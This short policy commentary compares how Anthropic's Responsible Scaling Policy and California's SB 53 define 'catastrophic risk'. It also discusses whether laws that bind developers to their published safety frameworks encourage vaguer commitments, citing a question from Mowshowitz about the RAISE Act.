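Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. SB 53 defines the term differently, and Anthropic deals with that definition in a separate document. An accident that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but probably not under the policy.

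Laws like SB 53 may discourage firm promises. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less. Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic avoided calling its new safety goals "commitments" because of SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act. That is less likely because Anthropic has a separate legal document, but a developer with only one policy would have a clear reason to keep it vague.
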